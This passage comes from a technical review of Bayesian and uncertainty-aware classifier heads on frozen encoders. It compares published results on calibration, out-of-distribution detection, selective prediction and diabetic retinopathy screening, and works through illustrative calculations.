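Fichera and colleagues tested Gaussian process heads on regression, where inference is exact and the only approximations are in the model. They trained on 1,000 images and tested on 250 from a different source, with five random splits. The features came from pretrained ConvNeXt and DINOv2 encoders or from the scattering transform, a cascade of fixed, untrained wavelet filters. The table gives the NLL for counting the pixels of cell nuclei, with test images from another institution, and for predicting household wealth from satellite images, with test images from countries absent from the training set.

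| Model | Cell nuclei | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Five small networks trained end to end | 11.00 | 7.77 |
| Gaussian process on scattering features | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Gaussian process on ConvNeXt Base | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian process on DINOv2 Base | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Fixed features with a Gaussian process head did far better than training a network on so few images. On a third task, measuring skin lesions, the Gaussian process head on DINOv2 Base features had an NLL of 1.80, worse than the trivial baseline's 1.52. The table reports the best configuration of each method, and the scattering features have more settings, so small differences between the last three rows mean little.

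None of these results isolate the effect of the head. The closest test used scattering features for the skin lesions and replaced the Gaussian process with five small deterministic networks. The networks had a lower average error than the Gaussian process (512 pixels against 543) but a much worse NLL (18.6 against 1.34), so their predicted variances were far too small. Judging by the trivial baseline's scores, a single constant variance matched to the networks' errors on the test images would have brought their NLL to about 1.05. A variance fitted to held-out images from the original source would do less well, because errors grow under the shift. The comparison still needed this correction, which is the regression equivalent of temperature scaling.

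### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues ran the broadest test of a Gaussian process head on frozen features for classification, using 16 encoders and four satellite datasets of 10 to 45 classes. They first tried the sparse variational method with a Matérn kernel, but the fits were unstable for several encoders. They got results they trusted only after switching to a linear kernel and further tuning the inducing points and the number of input dimensions.

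Fichera and colleagues, by contrast, often had numerical problems with the linear kernel and got good results from RBF and Matérn kernels. They used exact regression, where the linear kernel matrix becomes singular, apart from the noise term, once there are more examples than features. The Matérn kernel's instability in the satellite study may have come from lengthscales that didn't suit hundreds of features, although the softmax and the inducing points also make that fit harder. Whatever the cause, Lehmann and colleagues evaluated a Bayesian linear head with an inducing-point approximation, so their results don't show how well distance-based kernels work.

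On clean images, this head had an ECE of about 0.108, three times the linear probe's 0.036. Under heavy simulated cloud, it had about half the probe's overconfidence at similar accuracy. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, did not help under cloud. At medium cloud, it raised the average ECE of the satellite-pretrained encoders from 0.400 to 0.403.

The two results for the Bayesian head are probably connected. A head that is less confident everywhere will be underconfident on clean images and less overconfident on cloudy ones, and a deterministic head with a higher temperature would show the same pattern. The encoders' average accuracy was 0.84 on clean images and 0.15 under the heaviest cloud, where the probe's average confidence was about 0.65. If a task has ten classes and the probability outside the top class is spread evenly, a temperature that lowers clean confidence from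 0.84 to 0.73, enough to produce an ECE near 0.108, would lower 0.65 to about 0.53. By this rough calculation, overconfidence under the heaviest cloud would fall from 0.50 to 0.38, which is about half of the improvement that the Bayesian head achieved. The rest may come from variance that grew with the cloud.

The study did not tune its linear probe for calibration either. Lehmann and colleagues chose its regularisation strength by accuracy and deliberately kept the same strength when measuring ECE. They trained their ensemble of five linear probes with a different optimiser from the single probe. With the OLMo-Base encoder, the ensemble lowered NLL under medium cloud by 2.7, far more than nearly identical linear heads can gain by averaging. Regularisation or early stopping probably caused most of that difference, so a better-regularised single probe might also have narrowed the gap to the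 Bayesian head.

### Text and images on frozen CLIP features

Ortega and colleagues also compared eight kinds of linear head on frozen 512-dimensional CLIP features. They fitted a temperature for every method on held-out data, so this comparison has the deterministic reference that many others lack. The tasks were CIFAR-10 and DynaSent, a set of sentences with positive, negative or neutral sentiment. For DynaSent, they retrained each head on 82,288 sentences with three seeds after model selection. The shifted test set has 720 sentences from a later round, which people wrote to mislead a model. VIP, an older relative of GMVIP, builds its functions by combining a small set of functions sampled from the prior.

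| Head | DynaSent accuracy | DynaSent NLL | Shifted NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 57.61% | 0.8985 | 0.9335 | 93.93% | 0.1855 |
| Mean-field variational | 57.23% | 0.9031 | 0.9374 | 93.80% | 0.1872 |
| VIP | 59.30% | 0.8796 | 0.9209 | 94.42% | 0.1700 |
| GMVIP | 59.48% | 0.8769 | 0.9163 | 94.45% | 0.1667 |

The mean-field head, which uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, was slightly worse than the deterministic head on every score in the table. The two implicit-process heads were better on every score, and their gain on DynaSent was several times the variation between seeds.

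The gain on DynaSent can hardly come from averaging over weights. With 82,288 examples, 512 features and probabilities around 0.5, the earlier limit gives an average logit variance near 0.03. The probit divisor is then about 1.005, so dividing by it leaves the logits almost unchanged. The implicit-process heads were nearly two percentage points more accurate, so they must have found better mean weights.

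Ortega and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for all eight methods and tuned the other settings separately. Most entries of CLIP's unit-length features are small, so a deterministic head may not reach its optimum at that rate. The implicit-process heads move many weights at once and could get closer to theirs in the same number of steps. Class balance is another possible explanation. About 56% of DynaSent's first-round training sentences are neutral, compared with a third of the test sentences. A head that relies less on the training frequencies would have an advantage on the test set, and a single temperature cannot correct a bias towards one class. Both explanations could be tested with a deterministic head that has its own learning rate and an offset per class fitted on the held-out sentences.

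### Heads with more than one layer

A head can also be non-linear because it has a hidden layer. Thompson and colleagues argue that a VBLL classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features. Their head puts Gaussian distributions on the weights $W$ and $b$ of a ReLU layer and keeps the final readout deterministic:

$$\eta = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W\phi(x) + b) + c$$

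One method for heads with a hidden layer computes the distribution of each output exactly through its characteristic function, the Fourier transform of its density. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, so the method multiplies those of the hidden units' contributions. On CIFAR-100, its calibration error was about 35% below that of the next best method tested. Calibration error alone doesn't show whether the hidden layer helps to identify doubtful inputs. NLL at equal accuracy would be better evidence.

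Adding a hidden layer to the head also changes which deterministic baselines are fair. The minimum is a small deterministic network with temperature scaling, because a non-linear head may classify better than a linear probe for reasons unrelated to its posterior. An ensemble of such networks on one frozen encoder is also a strong baseline, because the training loss is no longer convex in the weights and separately trained heads can reach different solutions.

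A deep Gaussian process uses the outputs of one Gaussian process layer as the inputs of the next, which makes the posterior over the inducing values far from Gaussian. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a differential equation that moves random starting values to plausible inducing values. Across seven regression datasets with matched seeds, this method beat an earlier sampler on the two largest, tied on two and lost on three small ones. On the Power dataset, its NLL was 0.012, only slightly better than the 0.017 of the standard method with Gaussian posteriors.

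On image classification, Xu and colleagues report a much lower NLL than deep Gaussian processes with simpler posteriors, at about the same error rate. They attribute the improvement partly to calibration and partly to fewer extreme losses on individual examples. Temperature scaling also lowers NLL without changing the error rate, so the result is evidence for one way of fitting a deep Gaussian process over another, but gives no reason to prefer either to a temperature-scaled linear head.

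## Inputs unlike the training data

Any head on a frozen encoder receives only the feature vector $\phi(x)$ of an input. It can flag an unfamiliar input only if the encoder maps that input to a direction or region of feature space that the training examples did not cover. The posterior must also be wide there, which depends on the prior precision, and the developer must use a score that responds to that width. If the encoder gives the input features similar to those of the training examples, no choice of prior or score can help.

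### Cats, trucks and a dog

Suppose a head with no offset and a prior precision of 1 separates cats from trucks using two features. Its training set has 50 cats with features $(2,0)$ and 50 trucks with features $(-2,0)$. The most probable weight vector is about $(2.24, 0)$, which gives every cat a logit of 4.5 and a probability of 0.989. The curvature there is 0.011, so the posterior precision is $1 + 100 \times 0.011 \times 4 \approx 5.4$ along the first feature and stays at the prior's value of 1 along the second. An input with features $(a, b)$ therefore has a logit variance of $a^2/5.4 + b^2$.

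An encoder trained only to separate cats from trucks is not trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so it may give a photograph of a dog the same features as a cat, $(2,0)$. The dog then gets the same logit and variance as the cat, and every head on these features is equally confident about both. Researchers call this feature collapse. An encoder pretrained on many kinds of images may have a second feature that responds to dogs and give the dog $(2,2)$. The deterministic head gives that feature zero weight, so its logit doesn't change, but the Bayesian head's logit variance rises sixfold.

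The table also includes a blurred image of a cat, whose features have shrunk to $(1,0)$. The averaged probabilities come from numerical integration, and the distance is measured to the nearest training example.

| Input | Features | Top probability, deterministic | Top probability, averaged | Logit variance | Mutual information | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | $(2,0)$ | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.74 | 0.006 | 0 |
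| Dog, collapsed | $(2,0)$ | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.74 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Dog, separate feature | $(2,2)$ | 0.989 | 0.944 | 4.74 | 0.076 | 2 |
| Blurred cat | $(1,0)$ | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 1 |

All five scores miss the dog whose features collapse onto those of a known class. When the dog's features are separate, every score except the deterministic probability detects it. However, the averaged probability rates the blurred cat as less like the training data than this dog, because that score also falls when an input is near the boundary between known classes. The logit variance rates the blurred cat as more familiar than a sharp one, because the variance of a linear head shrinks as the feature vector gets shorter.

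### How often features collapse

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced feature collapse with real images. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the three known classes, but the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

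To measure how much of the difference between ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) images larger encoders lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of the two, using examples of both. Real detectors don't have OOD examples to train on, so the classifier's errors indicate how much the features themselves fail to separate. With ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet, as the unfamiliar data, some error remained for every encoder, including more than 5% for the largest DINOv2 model. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method based on features. That is a little too strong, because their classifier is linear, while logit variance is quadratic in the features and nearest-neighbour distance can follow curved boundaries.

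Pretraining on broad data reduces the problem. When Li and colleagues scored images by the highest softmax probability, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 77% on the ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 56% for the largest DINOv2 model. Last-layer variance should therefore work relatively well with a frozen general-purpose encoder and a head for a few classes, because the encoder has probably learned features for many things that the head's training set lacks. Broad pretraining can also inflate benchmark results. Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the OOD images come.

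Training can also discourage collapse directly, for example by limiting how much the encoder stretches distances between inputs, as SNGP does. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues tested such a limit, together with connections that let inputs bypass layers, on a small CIFAR-10 network. This raised a last-layer ensemble's AUROC on house-number photographs from 0.676 to 0.737, still below what stronger networks achieved without the limit. Someone who downloads a finished encoder can't make either change.

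### New classes and damaged images

Researchers usually divide unfamiliar inputs by whether a correct label exists. A photograph from a class outside the label set has no correct label, so the head should reject it. Such a class is near out-of-distribution (OOD) if it resembles the known classes, as CIFAR-100's animals resemble those of CIFAR-10, and far OOD if it does not, as with house numbers. A blurred or noisy photograph of a cat still has a correct label. Li and colleagues call this a covariate shift, and the head should ideally still answer "cat", with a confidence that matches its reduced accuracy.

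Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect because the encoder is more likely to give them features like those of a known class. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored images by the logit variance of the predicted class. An ordinary Bayesian last layer had an AUROC of 0.88 for house numbers and 0.62 for CIFAR-100.

Improving a network's detection of new classes can make it less accurate on damaged images. One way to improve detection is outlier exposure, which trains the network to give all classes equal probability on a collection of outside images. When Li and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network detected most kinds of new classes better, but its accuracy on shifted images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. They also point out that designers choose architectures and data augmentation to keep predictions the same under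 harmless changes. A head on such an encoder has little information about the change, which helps while the predictions stay right but hurts once they go wrong, as in the satellite images where encoders with more stable features made more confident mistakes.

An evaluation should therefore treat new classes and damaged images separately. AUROC and FPR95 suit new classes, while damaged images call for NLL and the Brier score on the true labels, because a head that rejected every blurred image of a cat would score well as a detector even though it failed to classify the cats.

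### Choosing a score

The maximum probability takes the least computation of any score and is a strong baseline, but it can be low either because the input is unfamiliar or because several labels fit it. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, so a good classifier should be unsure about them even though they are ordinary inputs. When Li and colleagues compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of scores based on logits fell to about 0.6. Conversely, ImageNet classifiers were so confident on photographs of striped textures that these scores did about as well as chance.

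Mutual information excludes the uncertainty that all weight draws share. For two classes and a small logit variance $v$, it is approximately $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)\,v$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of either class. An ambiguous photograph with familiar features has a small $v$ and thus a low score. But the factor $p(1-p)$ also lowers the score of an input that the head classifies very confidently, even if its features are unfamiliar. Using the logit variance itself as the score avoids this effect.

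Distance in feature space needs neither a posterior nor class probabilities. One version is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example, which requires keeping all the training features. Another is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$,

$$D(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top R^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c),$$

where $R$ is the covariance of the training features within classes. It is closely related to the logit variance. If all training examples have the same curvature $c$, then

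$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\Big(\alpha I + c\sum_n \phi_n\phi_n^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

Both formulas multiply a feature vector by an inverse matrix built from the training features, so both give large values along directions where those features hardly vary. They differ because the Mahalanobis distance is measured from a class mean instead of the origin, and because the prior precision $\alpha$ limits the variance in those directions.

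Gillis and colleagues compared such scores on one frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as inputs near the training data, and handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as inputs far from it.

| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.859 | 0.909 | 53% | 28% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.820 | 0.920 | 58% | 25% |
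| Nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.934 | 43% | 22% |
| Mutual information of 32 plain linear heads | 0.812 | 0.858 | 90% | 90% |

The nearest-neighbour score came first in every column, although it uses no distribution over weights. Storing 512 features for each of 50,000 images takes about 100 megabytes, so memory is rarely the obstacle. A Bayesian head meant only to detect new classes should have to beat this score, but most comparisons of Bayesian heads leave it out.

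All these scores have to weight the directions of feature space without information about which kind of unfamiliar input will come. When Li and colleagues used the images in each OOD set to select the best directions for detecting it, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions selected for one set worsened detection of the others. Logit variance has the same limitation, because it weights each direction only by how well the training data cover it.

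The length of the feature vector also causes problems. Gillis and colleagues used unlabeled training features to learn a set of perpendicular directions along which those features are close to zero, then scored each input by how far its features extend along them. On four frozen networks, dividing this score by the length of the feature vector raised the near AUROC by 0.16 to 0.18, because a long vector in a familiar direction no longer counted as unusual. On far inputs, the division helped three of the networks but lowered the AUROC of the fourth from 0.79 to 0.30. In that network, house numbers differed from CIFAR images mainly in the length of their features. In the example above, dividing each logit variance by the squared length gives 0.18 for both the sharp and the blurred cat and 0.59 for the dog with a separate feature. A linear Bayesian head could use the same correction, with the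 same risk.

### The vanishing-uncertainty argument

Li and colleagues also object in principle to using uncertainty about weights to detect OOD inputs. This uncertainty comes from limited data, so with unlimited data from the known classes, the posterior narrows to a point and the head becomes certain of its weights. If uncertainty about weights were the right measure of unfamiliarity, no inputs would then be OOD. But dogs would still be OOD for a head trained only on cats and trucks, however large the training set. They conclude that uncertainty about weights and unfamiliarity are different quantities, and that detection based on uncertainty about weights gets worse as data from the known classes accumulate.

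In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet supplied frozen features, and a linear head learned to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. A Laplace approximation to the head's posterior was fitted with increasing amounts of training data, and the maximum averaged probability was plotted over a two-dimensional projection of the logits. As the training data increased, the posterior contracted, and detection of inputs unlike the training data worsened, approaching that of the deterministic head. This result is shown only in a plot, without scores.

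The result agrees with the earlier limit on logit variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of examples. But it applies to the maximum averaged probability, which combines the mean logit with the variance. Under the probit approximation, that score depends on $m/\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v}$, and as $v$ shrinks only the mean logit $m$ is left. A detector that uses the variance alone behaves differently. When the training features cover every direction and there are many examples,

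$$v(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\phi(x)^\top M^{-1}\phi(x),$$

where $M$ is the average of $c_n\phi_n\phi_n^\top$ over the training set. More data reduces the variance of every input by the same factor. An input with ten times the variance of another still has ten times the variance after the training set grows a hundredfold. AUROC therefore settles at a fixed value instead of falling to chance. For small variances the same is true of mutual information.

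More training data need not shrink the variance in directions that the training features do not cover. If the head for cats and trucks is trained on 10,000 images instead of 100, the logit variance for a cat falls from 0.74 to 0.42. The variance for the dog with the separate feature stays at 4.42, because none of the new images has that feature. The dog's averaged probability still rises from 0.944 to about 0.998, because the mean logit grows.

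The common practice of using a fixed weight decay on the average loss removes even this remaining variance. The prior precision then grows with the number of examples, so variance shrinks in uncovered directions as well as covered ones. The ranking of inputs by variance stays stable, but the averaged probabilities approach those of the deterministic head. Anyone repeating the three-class test should keep the prior precision fixed and report logit variance as well as the maximum probability.

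Wilson and colleagues provide evidence that the surviving variance can be useful. Their method samples from a posterior that assumes no noise in the targets, so the variance of an input comes only from the part of its feature vector outside the span of the training features. The sampler in effect treats the weakest directions as outside that span too, and in the networks they examined, most eigenvalues of the matrix $\sum_n \phi_n\phi_n^\top$ were less than a thousandth of the largest. For a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images, the mutual information from the last layer separated correctly classified ImageNet photographs from photographs of unfamiliar plants with an AUROC of 0.918. The comparison had no maximum-probability or nearest-neighbour baseline, so it doesn't show whether this separation required the posterior.

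The objection is still partly right. A small variance does not mean that an input belongs to a known class, as the example of the dog with collapsed features shows. The variance also shrinks as the training set grows, so a threshold chosen with 1,000 training examples will accept almost everything with 100,000 and has to be fitted again. In the limit, the variance ranks inputs by $\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi$, a measure of distance from the training features that can be computed without a posterior. Marković and colleagues' probit head avoids the shrinkage by adding process noise, and its good detection on CIFAR seemed to depend on that noise.

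### Does the encoder's own uncertainty matter?

A Bayesian last layer may also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs because it treats the encoder's weights as known exactly. Methods that account for uncertainty in those weights usually linearise the network, approximating its output as a linear function of small changes to all the weights. Each input then has a feature vector with one entry per weight, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The last layer's features are the entries for the final weights, and the kernel built from the whole vector is the neural tangent kernel.

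Two inputs with identical last-layer features can have different derivatives with respect to the weights of earlier layers. Linearising the whole network could therefore, in principle, distinguish a dog from a cat even if their last-layer features are identical.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues hold that leaving out the earlier layers makes the variance too small. Their remedy, described earlier, widens the prior covariance from $I$ to $I + A^\top A$. The theorem that this never lowers the variance follows from the posterior formula. Widening the prior never raises its precision in any direction, and the data contribute the same precision as before, so the variance cannot fall. The theorem compares two methods, so it shows the ordinary variance to be too small only if the Gaussian process for the whole network is the correct reference.

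Widening the prior increases the posterior variance most in directions where the training data provide little information. If the prior variance in some direction rises from 1 to 4, the posterior variance there rises by less than 1% when the training examples contribute a precision of 99, but quadruples when they contribute none. This increases the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar directions, which should help detect inputs unlike the training data.

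In their experiments it did:

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Ordinary last layer | With the wider prior |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Red wines / white wines | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On the wine data, VBLL had an AUROC of 0.95 without using any features from earlier layers, almost the same as the wider prior. This suggests that a better-fitted last layer can close most of the gap. Predicting the earlier derivatives from the last-layer features cannot undo feature collapse, because two inputs with the same features still have the same variance.

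Wilson and colleagues compared linearising all the weights with linearising only the last layer, using the same trained networks and sampler. The table gives AUROCs for using mutual information to separate correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Whole network | Last layer | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.919 |
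| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.887 | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet / plants | 0.895 | 0.918 | not run |

The largest advantage for the whole network on any of the ResNets was 0.029, for a network trained on house numbers. The choice of score mattered more. On ImageNet, the last layer's AUROC was 0.918 with mutual information and 0.773 with the variance of the top probability, although both used the same posterior samples. The CIFAR-10 row comes closest to testing collapse, and the derivatives from the earlier layers added only 0.007 there.

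The language experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews. The score was again an AUROC, but it measured how well the variance separated right answers from wrong ones on ordinary reviews, so it isn't evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The last layer reached 0.823 and the whole network 0.842, with standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.015 over five runs. The last layer took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and needed 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71. Five runs can't rule out a real difference of 0.02 or 0.03, but few users would accept ten times the computing time for it.

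The two papers do not contradict each other, because one proves an inequality between the sizes of two variances and the other finds that two variances are about equally informative. A variance that is too small by a constant factor ranks inputs in the same order, and tuning its scale fixes its effect on probabilities. For their comparison of predictive probabilities, Wilson and colleagues tuned the scale of each method's variance on 2,000 held-out images. Their sampler assumes no noise, so changing the prior variance multiplies all their variances equally. The ordinary head of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues had a fixed prior. In a model with noise, a wider prior also changes the order, by raising the relative variance in directions the training data do not cover. This could explain the better detection that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found. Tuning the ordinary head's prior precision before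 adding the earlier layers' features would settle most of the remaining dispute.

Wilson and colleagues infer that a network's uncertainty lies in how it uses its features, not in the features themselves, but their results are a reason for caution. The deep ensemble, whose members learned different features, had the highest AUROC in both comparisons that included it. For the network trained on house numbers, it scored 0.957 against 0.906 for the last layer.

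### Averaging over several encoders

With frozen encoders, the nearest equivalent of a deep ensemble is to download several encoders and train a head on each. If one encoder places dogs among the cats and another places them among the trucks, the heads will disagree, and their average probability will fall to about one half. This is the only remedy for collapse described here that doesn't require changing how an encoder was trained, but it works only if the encoders make different mistakes.

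Park (2025), in *Revisiting Bayesian Model Averaging in the Era of Foundation Models*, does this with up to eight encoders from OpenCLIP, an open collection of models trained on images with captions. Each encoder $M_l$ gets its own linear head, and the prediction is

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{l} p(y \mid x, M_l, \mathcal{D})\; p(M_l \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

The weight $p(M_l \mid \mathcal{D})$ is proportional to the encoder's prior probability times the marginal likelihood of the training labels under that encoder and its head. Park reports better image classification with these weights than with equal weights.

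These weights have a drawback for recognising unfamiliar inputs, similar to the one Li and colleagues describe for a single head. Because marginal likelihoods multiply over examples, an encoder whose log marginal likelihood is better by only 0.01 per example gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the other's weight after 1,000 examples. The average then consists almost entirely of that encoder, so the disagreement between encoders is lost. Equal weights preserve the disagreement but reduce accuracy somewhat if an encoder is poor. Park also warns that weights based on the training data may be unreliable when the test data differ a lot from them.

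For inputs unlike the training data, Park proposes choosing the weights so that the averaged predictions have low entropy, which needs no labels. Park justifies this with an inequality, interpreted as showing that the entropy of the averaged prediction is at most that of any single model's prediction. But the inequality bounds the cross-entropy between the average and a single model, and the average usually has higher entropy than a single model's prediction. If one encoder gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, while their average has an entropy of 0.69. Minimizing the entropy would put all the weight on one encoder, which discards the disagreement that marks an unfamiliar input. The method may still improve accuracy on shifted images of known classes, which is Park's purpose.

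Using several encoders also takes substantial compute, since every input has to pass through all of them. Park's eight encoders have about 17 billion weights in total, and the largest needs 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. Three of them were trained on the same collection of captioned images, LAION-2B, so the eight probably make less independent mistakes than they would if each had been trained on different data.

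### Forcing heads on one encoder to disagree

An ensemble of heads on a single encoder avoids that cost, but linear heads on the same features converge to nearly the same weights. The covariance last-layer ensemble of Gillis and colleagues is a way to keep them apart. Each head $k$ first computes a small vector $z_k(x)$ of $D$ activations and then its logits. Training adds a penalty to the cross-entropy:

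$$\Omega = \frac{1}{KD}\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N} Z^\top Z - I \Big\rVert_F^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of heads, each row of $Z$ holds the centred activations of all heads for one example, and the norm is the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero when every activation has variance 1 and no two are correlated, within a head or between heads. Making the extra layer's weights perpendicular instead has almost no effect, because the next layer can undo the change.

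On the frozen ResNet-18, an ensemble of 32 two-layer heads with this penalty had an AUROC of 0.858 on near images and 0.912 on far ones. Without the penalty, the same heads had 0.725 and 0.758. The ensemble's ECE on ordinary images was 0.008, compared with 0.044 for linear heads with perpendicular weights. On a stronger network, its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.034 against 0.029. The penalty's strength also needs tuning. At eight times the best value, the AUROCs on the ResNet-18 fell to 0.765 and 0.833, and the ECE rose to as much as 0.206.

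Even with the penalty, the ensemble's AUROC only matched that of one deterministic head and was lower than that of nearest neighbours. Its FPR95 on the near images was 66%, compared with 53% for the single head and 43% for nearest neighbours.

The penalty can also make heads disagree on the wrong inputs. On a small network with 81% accuracy, it raised the variance between the predictions of ten heads on ordinary images from 0.05 to 9.3 thousandths, compared with 22.1 thousandths for ten separately trained networks. But detection got worse. The AUROC on near out-of-distribution inputs was 0.591, compared with 0.644 for heads with perpendicular weights and 0.623 for the maximum probability of a single network. The penalty makes the heads differ on the training images but doesn't require them to differ more on unfamiliar ones. A posterior covariance gives higher variance on unfamiliar inputs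 by construction, at least when the encoder places them in feature directions that the training data don't cover.

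## Decisions that use the uncertainty

A system can use its uncertainty to decide which cases to pass to a person, or what to try or label next. To pass on the right cases, a head only has to rank them well by uncertainty. To choose what to try next, it also has to represent how its predictions for different inputs depend on each other. None of the scores described so far measure that dependence.

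### Deferring the least certain cases

Selective prediction combines a classifier with a confidence score $g(x)$ and a threshold. The classifier answers when the score reaches the threshold and defers the case otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

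*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) plots accuracy instead of risk and compares each curve with the best one possible at the same overall accuracy $a$. A perfect score would rank every correct answer above every mistake, so accuracy would be 1 up to a coverage of $a$ and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. Of the three heads that each got nine cases out of ten right, A and B fall short of this curve. They gave all ten cases the same confidence, so they could only defer two at random, which leaves the expected accuracy at 90%. Head C could defer its two doubtful cases and get the other eight right.

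Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no score can tell in advance which of several equally ambiguous cases will go wrong. The rest is ranking error:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c^\star\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c\big]$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's answer for $x$ is correct, $A_c$ is the set of cases that the score accepts, and $A_c^\star$ is the set of the same size with the highest $\eta$. Only changing how the score ranks the cases can reduce this term.

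### What a temperature can reorder

In a two-class problem with logit $m$, the confidence after temperature scaling is $\sigma(|m|/T)$. This increases with $|m|$ at every $T$, so the scaled head defers the same cases as the raw one at any given coverage.

With more than two classes, a single temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose the top class of one input leads one rival by 1 and the other eight by 20, while the top class of another input leads all nine rivals by 4. At $T=1$ their confidences are 0.73 and 0.86. At $T=2$ they are 0.62 and 0.45, because flattening moves more probability to the second input's nine rivals than to the first input's one close rival. Such reversals need very different patterns of logits, and Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly improved the ranking. It can also make the ranking worse, as it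 did on ImageNet in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark.

The input-dependent temperature of a Bayesian head can change how cases rank by confidence, even with two classes. If one input has a mean logit of 3 and a variance of 11, and another has a mean logit of 2.5 and a variance of 0.11, a deterministic head gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.92, while the probit approximation gives 0.79 and 0.92. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists heads that use the features among the ways to improve a ranking, along with ensembles and scores that are not a monotone function of the original confidence. The new ranking is better only if the variance is larger where the model makes mistakes. With many labels per feature, the variances on ordinary inputs are all small, and only cases that were already close in rank change order.

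### Retinal screening with frozen features

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, has to find the patients who need a specialist. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, trained heads for this task on RETFound, a vision transformer pretrained on retinal images. The frozen encoder turned each photograph into 1,024 features. On the disease's scale of 0 to 4, grades 2 and above counted as needing referral.

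The first dataset, APTOS 2019, has 2,930 training photographs. The results below are for its 366 validation photographs, of which 154 needed referral. The variational and Laplace heads have diagonal covariances. The SNGP-style head puts random cosine features and a diagonal precision on top of the frozen features. Mardhani kept several versions of each Bayesian head, selected by loss, by sensitivity (the share of referable cases the head catches), or by a balance of false negatives (missed referable cases) and false positives. AUROC here measures how well the probabilities rank referable cases above the others.

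| Head | Selected by | AUROC | ECE | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 0.958 | 0.035 | 17 | 27 |
| Softmax with temperature | – | 0.958 | 0.019 | 17 | 27 |
| Variational | Loss | 0.965 | 0.022 | 18 | 21 |
| Variational | Balance | 0.962 | 0.028 | 7 | 29 |
| Variational | Sensitivity | 0.961 | 0.032 | 6 | 33 |
| Laplace | Loss | 0.967 | 0.097 | 21 | 17 |
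| Laplace | Sensitivity | 0.959 | 0.090 | 8 | 30 |
| SNGP-style | Loss | 0.976 | 0.029 | 18 | 16 |
| SNGP-style | Sensitivity | 0.971 | 0.029 | 3 | 30 |

Temperature scaling gave the best ECE and, as it must mathematically, left the ranking and both error counts unchanged. False negatives dropped from 17 to between 3 and 8, mostly because of the selection rule. The variational head made 39 total mistakes whether Mardhani selected it by loss or by sensitivity, and the Laplace head made 38 either way. Selecting by sensitivity traded missed cases for false alarms, as lowering the decision threshold does. The softmax head had no version selected by sensitivity. The selection also seems to have used the same 366 photographs as the table, which would make the selected versions look better than they are.

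Mardhani also ran the threshold test. Lowering the threshold brought the softmax, variational and SNGP-style heads to zero false negatives but produced many false positives. For the SNGP-style head selected by sensitivity, a threshold of 0.20 gave 67 false positives among the 212 patients who needed no referral.

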